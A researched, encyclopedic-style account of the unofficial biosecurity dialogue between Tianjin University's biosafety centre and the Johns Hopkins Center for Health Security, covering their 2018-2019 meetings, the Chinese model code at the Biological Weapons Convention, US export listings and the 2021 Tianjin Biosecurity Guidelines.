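# Tianjin University's biosafety centre and its unofficial biosecurity talks with US experts

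## The two centres and how their channel was set up

From 2018 on, a research centre at a Chinese university and one at an American university held unofficial talks on how to prevent accidental or deliberate harm from modern biology. The Chinese side was the Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy at Tianjin University (the Tianjin centre). Its main American partner was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Johns Hopkins center), which studies epidemics and biological threats. The talks led to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a short joint text of ten voluntary principles. The two centres completed it in July 2021 with the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), the global network of national academies of science, engineering and medicine. Two months later, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded the guidelines to the Secretary-General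 on Beijing's instructions, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). The line between private and official was already unclear well before that.

### Terms, and one awkward translation

Diplomats classify international talks by their distance from government. In a Track II dialogue, people who do not represent their governments discuss a matter of state. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials take part alongside the private experts, but nobody negotiates. Americans and Chinese still hold Track II dialogues. In July 2025 experts from both countries' universities, think tanks and companies met in New Haven, Connecticut, for the tenth round of one on healthcare. They talked off the record, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2026) sets out where they agreed. Participants in such talks can try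 out ideas that an official could not voice, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous biological agents, such as through a needle prick in a lab, or their accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, loss or deliberate misuse of such agents, and of the knowledge and technology that go with them. Dual-use research, which scientists do for peaceful purposes but whose results others could use to cause harm, raises both concerns. In a much-debated case that became public in late 2011, researchers engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between ferrets because they wanted to learn how a human pandemic might start. Critics feared that the work could lead to an accident or give others instructions for causing harm. The *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012) of the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, as the Johns Hopkins center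 was then called, describes the dispute, in which several of the center's staff took part.

The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* covers both biosafety and biosecurity, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese law uses the term more broadly still. Yang Xue, a law professor at Tianjin University and a researcher at the Tianjin centre, explains this most clearly in *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究* (2024), a Chinese journal article on codes of conduct for scientists. Xue notes that China's Biosecurity Law applies the term to eight fields of activity. These include laboratory safety and defence against biological weapons, but also epidemics among people, animals and plants, biotechnology research, control over human genetic resources, invasive species and drug-resistant microbes. The law also ties the term to the state's capacity to protect national security and keep developing. Chinese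 has a narrower word for biosecurity, *shengwu anbao*, which Zha Daojiong, a professor of international studies at Peking University, explains in the South China Morning Post commentary *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*.

The Chinese titles of the Tianjin centre and the guidelines both contain *shengwu anquan*. The university translates the term as "biosafety" in the centre's name, but the English title of the guidelines uses "biosecurity". Much of the centre's work concerns an arms control treaty, although its English name suggests a focus on laboratory safety.

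That treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and has more than 180 member states. Members make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one. The treaty also lacks a system for checking whether members comply. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol meant to strengthen the treaty with binding measures, and the negotiations stopped (Zhao 2022, *Building up the defense line*, in the state magazine *Beijing Review*). Members continued to discuss softer measures, including codes of conduct for scientists. Xue counts nearly forty working papers on such codes between 2002 and 2012.

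### The Tianjin centre

Tianjin University founded its centre in September 2016, according to China Daily's *TJU's commitment to Biosafety* (2018). The director, Weiwen Zhang, is a professor of synthetic biology, which designs and builds new biological parts and organisms or redesigns existing ones. According to Tianjin University's *TJU Professor Zhang Weiwen Participates in Making UN International Science and Technology*, the World Organisation for Animal Health invited him to Paris as one of six experts to help draft rules on dual-use technology in veterinary laboratories.

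The centre's members come from biology, law, computer science and sociology, and the lawyers are prominent. *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a joint article with the Americans, has five authors who list the centre as an affiliation. Four of them, including Zhang, also list the university's law school. Leifan Wang, the article's co-first author, is an international lawyer licensed to practise in New York. WHO's short biography, *Leifan Wang*, places her at both the law school and the centre and credits her as a co-drafter of the guidelines.

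The centre worked with the Chinese government from its first weeks. In November 2016 its experts went to Geneva with the Foreign Ministry for the BWC's Eighth Review Conference, where China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct that the centre had drafted. China Daily reported that Ambassador Fu Cong, who led the Chinese delegation, spoke there of long-term cooperation between government departments and the centre. The centre was only two months old, so the ministry may have already known the scholars involved, or Fu may have been generous. Xue records that China had proposed the idea of a model code at a BWC meeting in 2015, a year before the centre opened.

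In December 2016 the Education Ministry made the centre one of its strategic research bases. In October 2017 Professor Li Bingzhi went to the US State Department on behalf of China's Ministry of Science and Technology for an exchange on carrying out the chemical and biological weapons conventions. China Daily includes the trip in its short history of the centre. What the two sides said is not public.

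In November 2017 the centre applied to register with the BWC as a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a status that lets a body attend the treaty's meetings and address them in its own name. China Daily's *Tianjin University attends Biological Weapons Convention* (2017) reports that it applied "with the support of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". The treaty's support unit approved the application, and on 5 December the centre made its first statement in Geneva, as one of twelve NGOs present and the first from China. Tianjin University calls it China's first non-governmental think tank on biosafety policy, but "non-governmental" refers to its status at the treaty's meetings and does not mean it is independent of the state. Zhang did not present it as independent either. When Tianjin's education authorities gathered the city's university think tanks in September 2018, he spoke on "Supporting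 China's International Efforts", as the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy's *Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy at Tianjin University was awarded as* (2018) reports.

### The Johns Hopkins center

The American centre is eighteen years older than Tianjin's. D.A. Henderson, who had directed the global campaign that eradicated smallpox, founded it at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 to study how a biological attack might hurt American civilians. It moved in 2003 to UPMC, a medical group in Pittsburgh, changed its name twice, and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017. Its director, Tom Inglesby, and deputy director, Anita Cicero, already held those posts when it was at UPMC.

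The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security claims a good deal of influence in Washington. In *Our History*, it credits Dark Winter, its 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, with helping to persuade the government to buy a national vaccine stockpile. It also says that its analysis informed the main US law on pandemic preparedness, passed in 2006, and that it helped drive the debate that led the government to pause funding for some experiments on potential pandemic pathogens. The center may overstate its influence in its own history, but it does have access to policymakers. Inglesby testified before Senate committees in 2011 and 2018. In May 2018 the center staged Clade X, an exercise in which an engineered virus kills 150 million people, and a month later a congressman cited it at a House hearing on renewing the preparedness law.

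The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gets its money from both foundations and government. Its *2018 Annual Report* lists Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, first among its funders, and the US Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security further down. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $40 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. Before it turned to Tianjin, the center had already started Track II dialogues with Southeast Asian countries in 2014 and with India in 2016.

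### When contact began

Published accounts differ by about six years on when the collaboration began. Zha, in the South China Morning Post, dates the collaboration between Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins centre to 2012. Taken literally, that date cannot be right for these two centres, because Tianjin's biosafety centre did not yet exist and the Johns Hopkins centre still belonged to UPMC.

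The Center for Biosecurity had contact with China around that time, but no visible contact with Tianjin. Inglesby and Cicero's *Center for Biosecurity Meets with Chinese Leaders in Public Health and Science* (2011) reported on a trip to learn how China detects and controls disease. The Virtual Biosecurity Center (2012) posted an online notice of this report under the same title that February, which may be one source of the 2012 date. In May 2012 the Center for Biosecurity hosted a US–China conference in Washington on responding to epidemics. The speakers from China named in its annual report worked for the national and Shanghai disease control centres, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a military medical university. None came from Tianjin University, and the subject was outbreaks, with no sign of synthetic biology or codes of conduct. A year later the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual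 Report 2012-2013* (2013) mentioned new partnerships in China without naming them.

After that, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Events Archive* lists three meetings with India and a multilateral dialogue between September 2016 and November 2017, but nothing with China. In its annual report for 2018, the center still wrote of "plans" for joint work with the first academic NGO in China devoted to biosafety, which is almost certainly the Tianjin centre.

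The Tianjin centre's own pages fit this later date, showing the two institutions at shared events only from 2018. That December, Zhang was the only expert from China at a Johns Hopkins forum in Geneva, according to the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy's *Prof. Weiwen Zhang spoke in the International Forum hosted by Johns Hopkins* (2018). In 2019, the two institutions agreed to cooperate on research and education and held a joint workshop in Washington. Xue says the partnership grew out of the two centres' shared status as NGOs at the BWC and began with biosecurity education. That would put its start no earlier than the Tianjin centre's registration in November 2017.

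Zha most likely conflated the American centre's acquaintance with Chinese health officials, which dates from 2011 or 2012, and its partnership with Tianjin, which took shape in 2018. Individual scientists may have had earlier links, but no published source documents any.

### How unofficial was it?

Xue's article gives the fullest account of why the channel exists, and it credits Beijing with the initiative. According to Xue, China noticed that Western biosecurity think tanks were shaping both their own governments' policies and the international debate, and that it had little experience of dealing with them. It therefore decided to develop its own internationally active think tanks and connect them to its policymaking. It helped the Tianjin centre register at the BWC, gave it the model code to draft, and "guided" it in opening "Track II diplomacy" with Johns Hopkins, which Xue describes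 as having considerable influence on US biosecurity decisions. On this account, Beijing chose Johns Hopkins because of that influence.

Xue works at the centre and is well placed to know, but also has reason to overstate how consistently the state guided the work, because Xue argues in the article that the Tianjin Guidelines are a public good that China has supplied to the world. Xue also puts the NGO registration before the drafting of the code, although the code went to Geneva in 2016 and the registration came a year later. Xue names no official and gives no date for the guidance, so it could have been anything from a standing instruction to a word of encouragement. Zha writes in a commentary that both the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported the partnership, but this is not fully independent support, since Xue thanks Zha for advice on the article.

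Even with those reservations, the core of the account holds up. The university acknowledges the Foreign Ministry's help with the registration, and Zhang told *Beijing Review* that the ministry had backed the centre in promoting the guidelines. The channel was unofficial in form, since the Chinese participants were professors with no mandate to negotiate. But the term is misleading about the channel's origin, because the Chinese government had helped to build it and wanted its results. The government's involvement made the channel more useful for passing messages, as what Americans told Zhang had a good chance of reaching the ministry. It also makes it harder to present the resulting text as the work of independent scientists.

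The American side looks different, though not purely private either. Inglesby explained its motives in *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019), published by the Chinese state media outlet CGTN: each country might learn from the other's practice, and keeping synthetic biology safe was "hard to do from a distance". He did not mention any request from Washington. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019) reports that Open Philanthropy paid for that year's joint meeting, but also lists speakers from the US State Department, the health department and the Pentagon's research agency, and from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Whatever the organisers called the meeting, the presence of these officials makes it Track 1.5 by the usual definition.

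The clearest statement of Washington's role in the guidelines comes from the InterAcademy Partnership, an international network of academies. In *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, it says that the drafters worked "in close liaison with" the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. A year later, Gronvall and colleagues, a group that included three Johns Hopkins staff, described the drafting without mentioning the State Department. Liaison could mean that American diplomats commented on drafts, or only that they received updates. No published US account makes clear which, and none suggests that Washington created or steered the channel the way Xue says Beijing did.

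## What was discussed in 2018 and 2019, and by whom

The two centres held three joint meetings in 2018 and 2019, two in Tianjin and one in Washington. Only the Washington meeting has a full published report, so most of the public evidence about what they discussed comes from one day, 26 July 2019. The university's websites have short notices about the earlier visits, which give little more than the speakers' names and topics.

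### Two visits to Tianjin

Cicero first visited Tianjin on 1 February 2018, with Caitlin Rivers, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins center. The Tianjin centre's *TJU-JHU Conference on Biosafety* (2018) dates the visit to 2017. That must be a mistake, because the centre posted the notice on 6 February 2018 and counted the Americans' next visit, in June, as their second of the year.

The day seems to have been mostly an introduction. Zhang spoke about his centre's history and the risks of synthetic biology and genome editing, and proposed ideas for long-term cooperation. Cicero and Rivers described their own centre's work. The other speakers, including Yang Xue and the dean of the law school, Sun Youhai, came from Tianjin's schools of law, chemical engineering, computer science and environmental science.

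Cicero and Rivers returned for a second workshop on 28 June, this time with their colleague Gigi Gronvall. It took place the day after a three-day international conference in the city on a code of conduct for scientists. The workshop's scientific talks had little to do with safety. According to the Tianjin centre's notice, *The 2nd Workshop on Biosafety between TJU and JHU* (2018), Zhang presented his research on cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, and Yi Wu, a chemical engineer, spoke about synthetic yeast chromosomes. The two sides then discussed joint applications for research projects and exchanges of scholars and students. Liao, in *The 2nd TJU-JHU Biosafety Workshop Held at TJU*, calls future cooperation the theme of the day. Liao reports only one shared conclusion on substance, that synthetic biology will benefit mankind if used appropriately.

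That is not much for a biosafety workshop, but the laboratory talks gave the American visitors, who worked on policy, some contact with researchers who build organisms. Yuan Yingjin, the vice-president who welcomed them on both visits, led the yeast group, which had published two papers in *Science*.

### Zhang's other meetings

Zhang was also beginning to attend international expert meetings regularly. He helped draft rules for veterinary laboratories at the World Organisation for Animal Health's meeting in Paris, held from 27 to 29 November, apparently in 2017. The other five experts came from the United States, Germany, France, Australia and Britain. Tianjin University reports that the draft incorporated Zhang's comments on assessing risk, the duties of academic institutions and involving the public. The organisation's *Guidelines for responsible conduct in veterinary research* (2024)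 covers the same subject and may have developed from that draft.

In August 2018 the BWC's members held a series of expert meetings in Geneva. Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil, who chaired the meeting on science and technology, invited two scientists, Zhang and Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, to speak as "Guests of the Meeting". On 9 August, six weeks after the Tianjin workshop, Zhang described what a code of conduct should contain and what China had learned from its own codes. On the same day the US delegation asked Gronvall to present its paper on gene editing, to which she had contributed as an outside expert. BWPP's *MX2* (2018), a daily report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, records both appearances.

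The next day Zhang chaired a side event on the code, at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's invitation. Nearly 90 people came, according to the Tianjin centre's *Development of a Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2018). They included Lyu Xiaodong, a deputy director in the ministry's arms control department, who spoke in Washington a year later. The slides for Zhang's talk, *Code of Conduct for Scientists in Life Sciences* (2018), list several developments that worried him. The price of synthesising DNA had fallen from $12 per base pair (the basic unit of the genetic code) in 2001 to three cents in 2016. Scientists had already synthesised a SARS-like bat virus and altered it so that it infected human cells better. Zhang also listed the H5N1 ferret experiments, the growth of amateur biology groups, and gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population and could upset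 an ecosystem.

Zhang was back in Geneva on 3 December for the Johns Hopkins center's own forum, which Open Philanthropy funded. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Global Forum on Scientific Advances Important to the Biological & Toxin Weapons* (2019), he warned that synthetic biology could widen economic disparities and that the world had no effective oversight of it. His slides, *Biotechnology innovation* (2018), include an informal survey, apparently of the 24 scientists and laboratory managers from 22 countries who had attended a training workshop in Wuhan that October. All of them saw risks in dual-use biotechnology and wanted governance, but they reported very little of it in their own countries. The answer listed for what resistance they expected to new rules was "No resistance because no action yet!"

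Separately from the Tianjin–Johns Hopkins talks, the US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts ran a series of workshops on infectious diseases and laboratory safety. At the fourth, in Harbin in January 2019, Zhang spoke about engineering with new biotechnology and Xue about managing dual-use risks, according to the Tianjin centre's *Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy at Tianjin University Participated in the* (2019). By May, the American academy was drafting plans for another round in Kunming that autumn, according to *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019).

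### An agreement and a training symposium

On 28 May 2019 the Tianjin centre announced that it had signed an educational cooperation agreement with the Johns Hopkins center. The terms, which closely match what the two sides had discussed the previous June, cover collaborative research, joint project applications, and exchanges of visiting scholars and students. The notice, *CBRS of Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019), includes no budget, duration or number of places, so the agreement looks more like a statement of intent than a programme. The only concrete item in the notice was the Washington meeting, which the centre called the "first move" under the agreement.

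A group of young Chinese scientists and officials arrived in Washington a few days before that meeting. From 23 to 25 July they attended a symposium of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, the Johns Hopkins center's early-career training programme. The Tianjin centre's *The CBRS Center Gathers Young Chinese Scientists* (2019) lists their employers as the Foreign Ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, Beijing University of Chemical Technology and Tianjin University. Several dozen young Americans also took part. On the last day the Chinese visitors held a panel on biosafety and biosecurity in China, and Zhang gave a keynote speech on how Chinese scientists were managing the risks of synthetic biology.

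The notice does not include the young participants' names or what they said. This is a pity, because three days among people of the same age and rank may have done more for mutual understanding than a day of speeches. Junior diplomats attended, which suggests that the ministry saw the channel as a place to train its own staff.

### The Washington meeting

More than 100 people attended "Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology" at the St. Regis Hotel on 26 July. Rivers and colleagues name sixteen, all speakers. Five came from China, including three who worked at Tianjin University. Five of the sixteen were serving officials: Lyu from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Christopher Park from the US State Department, Chris Hassell from the US health department, Renee Wegrzyn from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia who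 had chaired the BWC's annual meeting in 2018. Yuan could not travel to the United States, for reasons the report does not give, so Zhang delivered his remarks.

The morning began with the potential benefits of synthetic biology, which Pamela Silver, a Harvard biologist, presented as a way to build a world for ten billion people. Yuan put China's investment in synthetic biology research under its 2018–2022 plan at $330 million. In the discussion, someone proposed a new international meeting of experts modelled on Asilomar, the 1975 conference in California where biologists agreed on precautions for the first genetic engineering experiments.

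#### Laboratory safety and dual-use research

James Le Duc, who directed the high-security Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, argued that laboratories already had effective tools against the common risks. He drew four lessons from traditional biosafety. Human error is the greatest source of risk, so people need personal training and a mentor in the laboratory. The facility itself must be secure, which means following the regulations, controlling access and employing trustworthy people. Leaders must create a culture of safety through their own conduct. Institutions and industries can also set standards that reach beyond a single laboratory. His examples were biosafety committees and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order.

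These lessons work best in a laboratory with a director and controlled access. Patrick Boyle, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, pointed out that advances in the field were making it easier to enter. Zhang, speaking last, said that biosafety measures alone were not enough and that laboratories often implemented them poorly. He also said there were too few experts and too few university programmes to train them.

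Zhang explained the first point more fully in Tianjin University's *Chinese Experts Offer Solution to Synthetic Biology Security Challenges*. In 2017 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Zhang argued that locking stored strains in a safe no longer gives much protection if someone can build a virus from information on the internet. The example is a good one, but the price understates the difficulty because Evans's team had long experience with this family of viruses.

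David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, went further than any other speaker. He said that some projects are so risky that scientists should not do them at all, and that governments should consider which ones. Zhang wanted practitioners to act more responsibly, which would not necessarily rule out any experiment. The difference matters because a well-trained scientist in a well-run laboratory can still make a pathogen that would cause a pandemic if it escaped. But a ban requires someone to judge the danger before the results are in, and the earlier dispute over H5N1 had shown how much experts disagree about that. Rivers and colleagues do not record any reply to Relman from Zhang or the officials.

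Several speakers suggested ways to make caution part of ordinary work. Wegrzyn said that DARPA preferred research teams to identify the dual-use problems in their own projects and propose solutions. She also said that building safety in from the start led to better products. Lauren Oldfield, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that her employer had required a dual-use review of a project to synthesise a herpes virus, and that the review had changed how she thought about the risks. Fangzhong Wang, a lecturer at the Tianjin centre, wanted training at every stage of higher education instead of a single course.

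In one talk, Conghui Liu of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences described genetic changes he had made to an invasive snail that damages crops and ecosystems. The report does not say whether the altered snails had left the laboratory or whether anyone asked what might happen if they did.

#### National rules and how well they worked

Sun described China's biosecurity rules and acknowledged that their main weakness was enforcement. China had written its BWC obligations into national law and allowed only people with a specific clearance to store pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It had regulated dual-use technologies in 2002 and issued biosafety guidelines in 2004, which it revised in 2015. As an example of the enforcement problem, Sun cited the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who caused a scandal in November 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited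 as embryos. Sun said this work had subverted China's regulations and called for stronger action against people who break biosecurity laws.

Zhang's slides for the Geneva forum, held less than a week after He Jiankui presented his work in Hong Kong, show that Chinese guidelines already told scientists not to implant human embryos used for research. They also show that if a researcher skipped ethical review, the rules on biomedical research allowed local health authorities only to order a correction and issue criticism and a warning. Heavier penalties depended on other laws. After the births, Chinese scientific academies condemned He's work, and the genetics company BGI and 31 other firms published a pledge of self-discipline.

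Hassell then described the American system, beginning with the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, which his department used to review the riskiest experiments before funding them. The framework governed funding decisions, so it did not cover laboratories that used only private money. Rivers and colleagues call the framework "a set of recommendations". Hassell also discussed an official guide to safe practice and the need to ensure that an experiment's benefits justify the concerns it raises. He wanted oversight to keep pace with the science through a mix of binding law, softer rules and guidance within institutions.

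The two accounts show systems with different gaps. China had rules that a determined scientist could evade, and the United States relied heavily on conditions attached to public funding. Only Sun is on record as naming a failure in his own country. Hassell's overview was brief, so a lack of time may explain this better than any reluctance to admit faults.

Sun's call for stronger law was in line with work already under way in Beijing. Huang (2021) explains in *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* that China had been drafting new legislation since 2019 and that the pandemic sped it up. The law took effect in 2021, but a later review of Chinese legislation, *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, still found no effective regulatory restraint on new technologies such as synthetic biology.

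#### International rules

Lyu and Park spoke one after the other and identified similar problems. Lyu said that international collaboration on overseeing synthetic biology was unsatisfactory and that countries had to do more, despite the BWC and other efforts. In particular, she said, oversight had to keep up with the use of synthetic biology to make chemical products. Park said that governments shared too little information about the risks. He also said that existing frameworks such as the BWC could not deal with new risks, partly because no single body oversees dual-use technology and each risk falls to a different authority.

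Park was more specific than Lyu about the remedy. He wanted countries to create and test new principles, tools and guidelines together, presumably alongside the treaty. Lyu's proposals, at least as Rivers and colleagues summarise them, amount to a call for more effort. Neither official is on record as mentioning their governments' dispute, dating from 2001, over checking whether members comply with the BWC. Gjorgjinski took a position between the two, suggesting a larger version of the treaty's small support unit and three kinds of code for scientists: one to state ideals, one to educate and one that authorities could enforce.

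Zhang's emphasis changed with his audience. CGTN reported that in Washington he told China's Xinhua news agency that no country could make the rules for synthetic biology alone. In the article for Tianjin University, he urged China to assemble experts in diplomacy, military affairs, technology and law to take part in global rule-making and offer "Chinese wisdom". The two positions are compatible, but the second is also about influence, which fits Xue's account of why Beijing supported the channel.

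#### Agreement, omissions and format

Rivers and colleagues found "many common views" among the speakers and reported no disagreements. Their main findings were that the United States and China should help set standards for responsible research, that international governance is poorly equipped for the new technologies, and that existing safety tools remain useful but need additions. They also cited the model code that China and Pakistan had proposed to the BWC as an example of progress, which was a small diplomatic gain for Beijing. Inglesby and Zhang wanted to continue the talks, and Inglesby told Xinhua that "it will be a longer-term dialogue." The participants agreed to meet again, tentatively in China in 2020.

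Points this general were easy to agree on. Inglesby had opened the day with a much harder question, which was whether states have any right to know when another state is doing work that could lead to the uncontrolled spread of a lethal pathogen. The report doesn't include an answer from either side. It mentions that the audience discussed the balance between transparency and privacy, and the approvals that scientists need for risky research, but not what anyone said. It also omits the technological rivalry between the two countries, which Inglesby acknowledged to Xinhua that day.

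The format probably explains some of this. The meeting was Track 1.5 in its membership, but it ran much like a public conference. Unlike the private experts in a strict Track II dialogue, the officials in Washington spoke under their own names and job titles to a large audience, and the hosts published a summary of each talk. Those conditions give a diplomat good reason to stay close to established policy. The advantage was that Lyu and Park heard each other directly rather than through a professor. If anyone spoke more freely, it was probably during the breaks or at the smaller meetings in Tianjin.

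The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran its dialogue with India differently. It openly labelled the talks Track 1.5, and its *India–United States Track 1.5 Strategic Biosecurity Dialogue* (2023) lists participants, guest speakers and observers separately. US defence bodies sponsored the Indian talks described in the center's *US-India Strategic Dialogue on Biosecurity* (2019), while Open Philanthropy paid for the meeting with Tianjin. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy had given the center $16 million over three years, partly to reduce its dependence on government contracts and let it choose its own projects.

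Private money may have made the Chinese meeting easier to arrange, since a Pentagon sponsor would have been awkward for a Chinese diplomat. Defence institutions still had some part in the two centres' work. Wegrzyn shared the final panel with Zhang, and in September 2018 the Tianjin centre had co-hosted a workshop on biosafety and defence strategy that included the Chinese army's chemical defence college, according to the centre's *Experts gathered at Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy of Tianjin University* (2018).

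## How the joint guidelines were written as relations worsened

The guidelines that the two centres finished in July 2021 began as a Chinese diplomatic proposal more than five years earlier. The Americans joined in writing them only in the final six months. By then the pandemic had stopped the two sides from visiting each other, and the US government had put Tianjin University on a trade blacklist.

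### The Chinese model code

China had raised codes of conduct at the BWC as early as 2008, according to Xue's slides for a talk in Geneva, *Developing Code of Conduct for Biology Scientists Under the Framework of Convention* (2018). In December 2015 China proposed that the treaty's members draw up a model code for biologists, and Pakistan later co-sponsored the idea. Interest was low at the time. Xue explains in the 2024 article that members had not given codes a separate place in their programme for 2012 to 2015.

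A draft code followed in November 2016. In *CBRS experts drafted the Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2016), the Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy reports that Russia, the United States, Britain, Japan, Sweden, Spain and Iran all "showed widespread concern" about it. The quoted phrase is probably a clumsy translation of a Chinese phrase for close attention.

The draft in China and Pakistan's *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016) has nine articles, which cover ethics, law, research integrity, respect for research subjects, risk control, publication, popular science, institutions' duties and international exchange. According to the preamble, biologists "shall follow" the code. The preamble also includes the phrase "Community of Shared Future for Mankind", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

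The two governments wanted the Review Conference to decide on a model code, or to let later meetings discuss and approve one. The conference did not adopt the draft. Xue credits the proposal with two smaller gains, a line in the final document encouraging voluntary codes and a place on the agenda of later expert meetings. But the agenda item described the code as "voluntary" and "adaptable to national requirements", qualifications that were not in the Chinese proposal.

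### The Tianjin conference of 2018

Tianjin University, the Chinese government and the BWC's support unit jointly hosted the June 2018 conference on the code. The name of the later guidelines comes from that conference. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) reports that Gjorgjinski, the North Macedonian diplomat, suggested adding "Tianjin" to the proposal's title in recognition of the university's work.

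China and Pakistan submitted a revised proposal in Geneva on 6 August, according to the document register of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Xue's slides from four days later show a draft with ten parts. The article on law had become a line under ethics, and the draft had new parts on training and on awareness of dual-use research. The Arms Control Association's *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges* reports that many countries supported the code at that meeting.

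Xue acknowledged the limits of a code, quoting on one slide an American advisory board's view that a code can make good people better but will probably have little effect on malicious ones. According to the same slide, scientists will think a code has nothing to do with their own field if it is too broad, but fewer institutions will adopt it if it is too detailed.

### The pandemic

The participants in the 2019 Washington meeting had tentatively agreed to meet again in China in 2020, but there is no published record that they did. Wang and colleagues' history of the guidelines covers the 2018 conference and some later updates in Geneva, then goes straight to January 2021. If the meeting didn't take place, the pandemic is the obvious reason. From February 2020 the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and in late March China closed its borders to most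 foreigners.

The pandemic also delayed the BWC's 2020 expert meeting on science and technology until September 2021. The delay helped the drafters, who had a text ready by then.

The pandemic made it politically much harder for Chinese and American experts to discuss biosafety, as their governments argued over whether the virus could have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. On 26 May 2021, the day of the second drafting workshop, President Joe Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin, including the possibility of a laboratory accident. China presented the finished guidelines in Geneva that September. Amber Wang's South China Morning Post report, *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, described the launch in the context of this dispute.

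Shang and Dando (2020) argued that the shock of the pandemic made it the right time for the BWC's members to agree on a code, as China had proposed. Wang and colleagues also cited the pandemic as proof that the task was urgent.

### The Entity List

On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department added Tianjin University to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send US goods and technology to the foreign parties on this list. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), alleges that five people, working with the university through its College of Precision Instruments and Optoelectronic Engineering, stole trade secrets from US companies more than a dozen times. A grand jury had indicted the five in April 2015 over technology from the chipmakers Avago and Skyworks. The notice's passage on the university does not mention biology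 or the biosafety centre.

It is unclear why the department acted more than five years after the indictment. The same rule listed 76 other parties for various reasons, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2020) suggested that officials may have been clearing pending cases before the year ended and a new administration took office. If so, the timing was unrelated to the biosecurity talks.

Under the listing, anyone who wants to supply the university with an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. Mayer Brown's *US Imposes Technology Transfer and Export Restrictions on Dozens of Chinese Companies* (2020) explains that this applies to goods, software and technology, however ordinary. The law firm adds that the government had still granted some licences under this policy.

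The listing does not forbid Americans to meet the university's staff, talk to them by video or write ethical principles with them, but passing on unpublished technical know-how can count as an export. The listing was therefore a bigger problem for the laboratory research and exchanges of scholars that the two centres had agreed on in 2019 than for their policy talks. For example, Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024) asks staff to contact the export compliance office if they want to host a visitor from a listed institution, and treats a student's enrolment at one as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks.

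Tianjin University was still on the list in January 2024, according to Caltech's page from that month, and there is no sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security has removed it since. Under the bureau's rules, a listed party must request removal in writing, and the committee of government departments that decides on listings must agree unanimously.

A separate Pentagon list, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, also names the university. It came out on 23 July 2026, according to a University of Illinois notice to its researchers. The Pentagon cannot fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any listed institution. This does not rule out policy talks either, but an American centre that takes defence money, as the Johns Hopkins center has, now has more reason to be careful.

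### Writing the joint text

The three organisations began drafting the guidelines in January 2021, within weeks of the Entity List decision. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* lists three documents that inspired them: the Chinese and Pakistani code, the IAP's 2005 statement on biosecurity, and the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar set of principles for chemists.

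Gronvall led the Johns Hopkins team, which included Cicero. Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, drafted and edited parts of the text and helped plan two online workshops. Twenty-one biologists and experts on governing research discussed the foundations of the guidelines at the first workshop, on 8 April. Participants also sent written comments. They met again on 26 May to agree on the text, and the two centres presented it at a BWC webinar on 29 June.

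The IAP endorsed the guidelines on 7 July, but its endorsement was not fully independent because it had helped write them. One of its committees reviewed the text, and its steering committee then signed on behalf of more than 140 member academies. Over 60 national academies had endorsed the 2005 statement.

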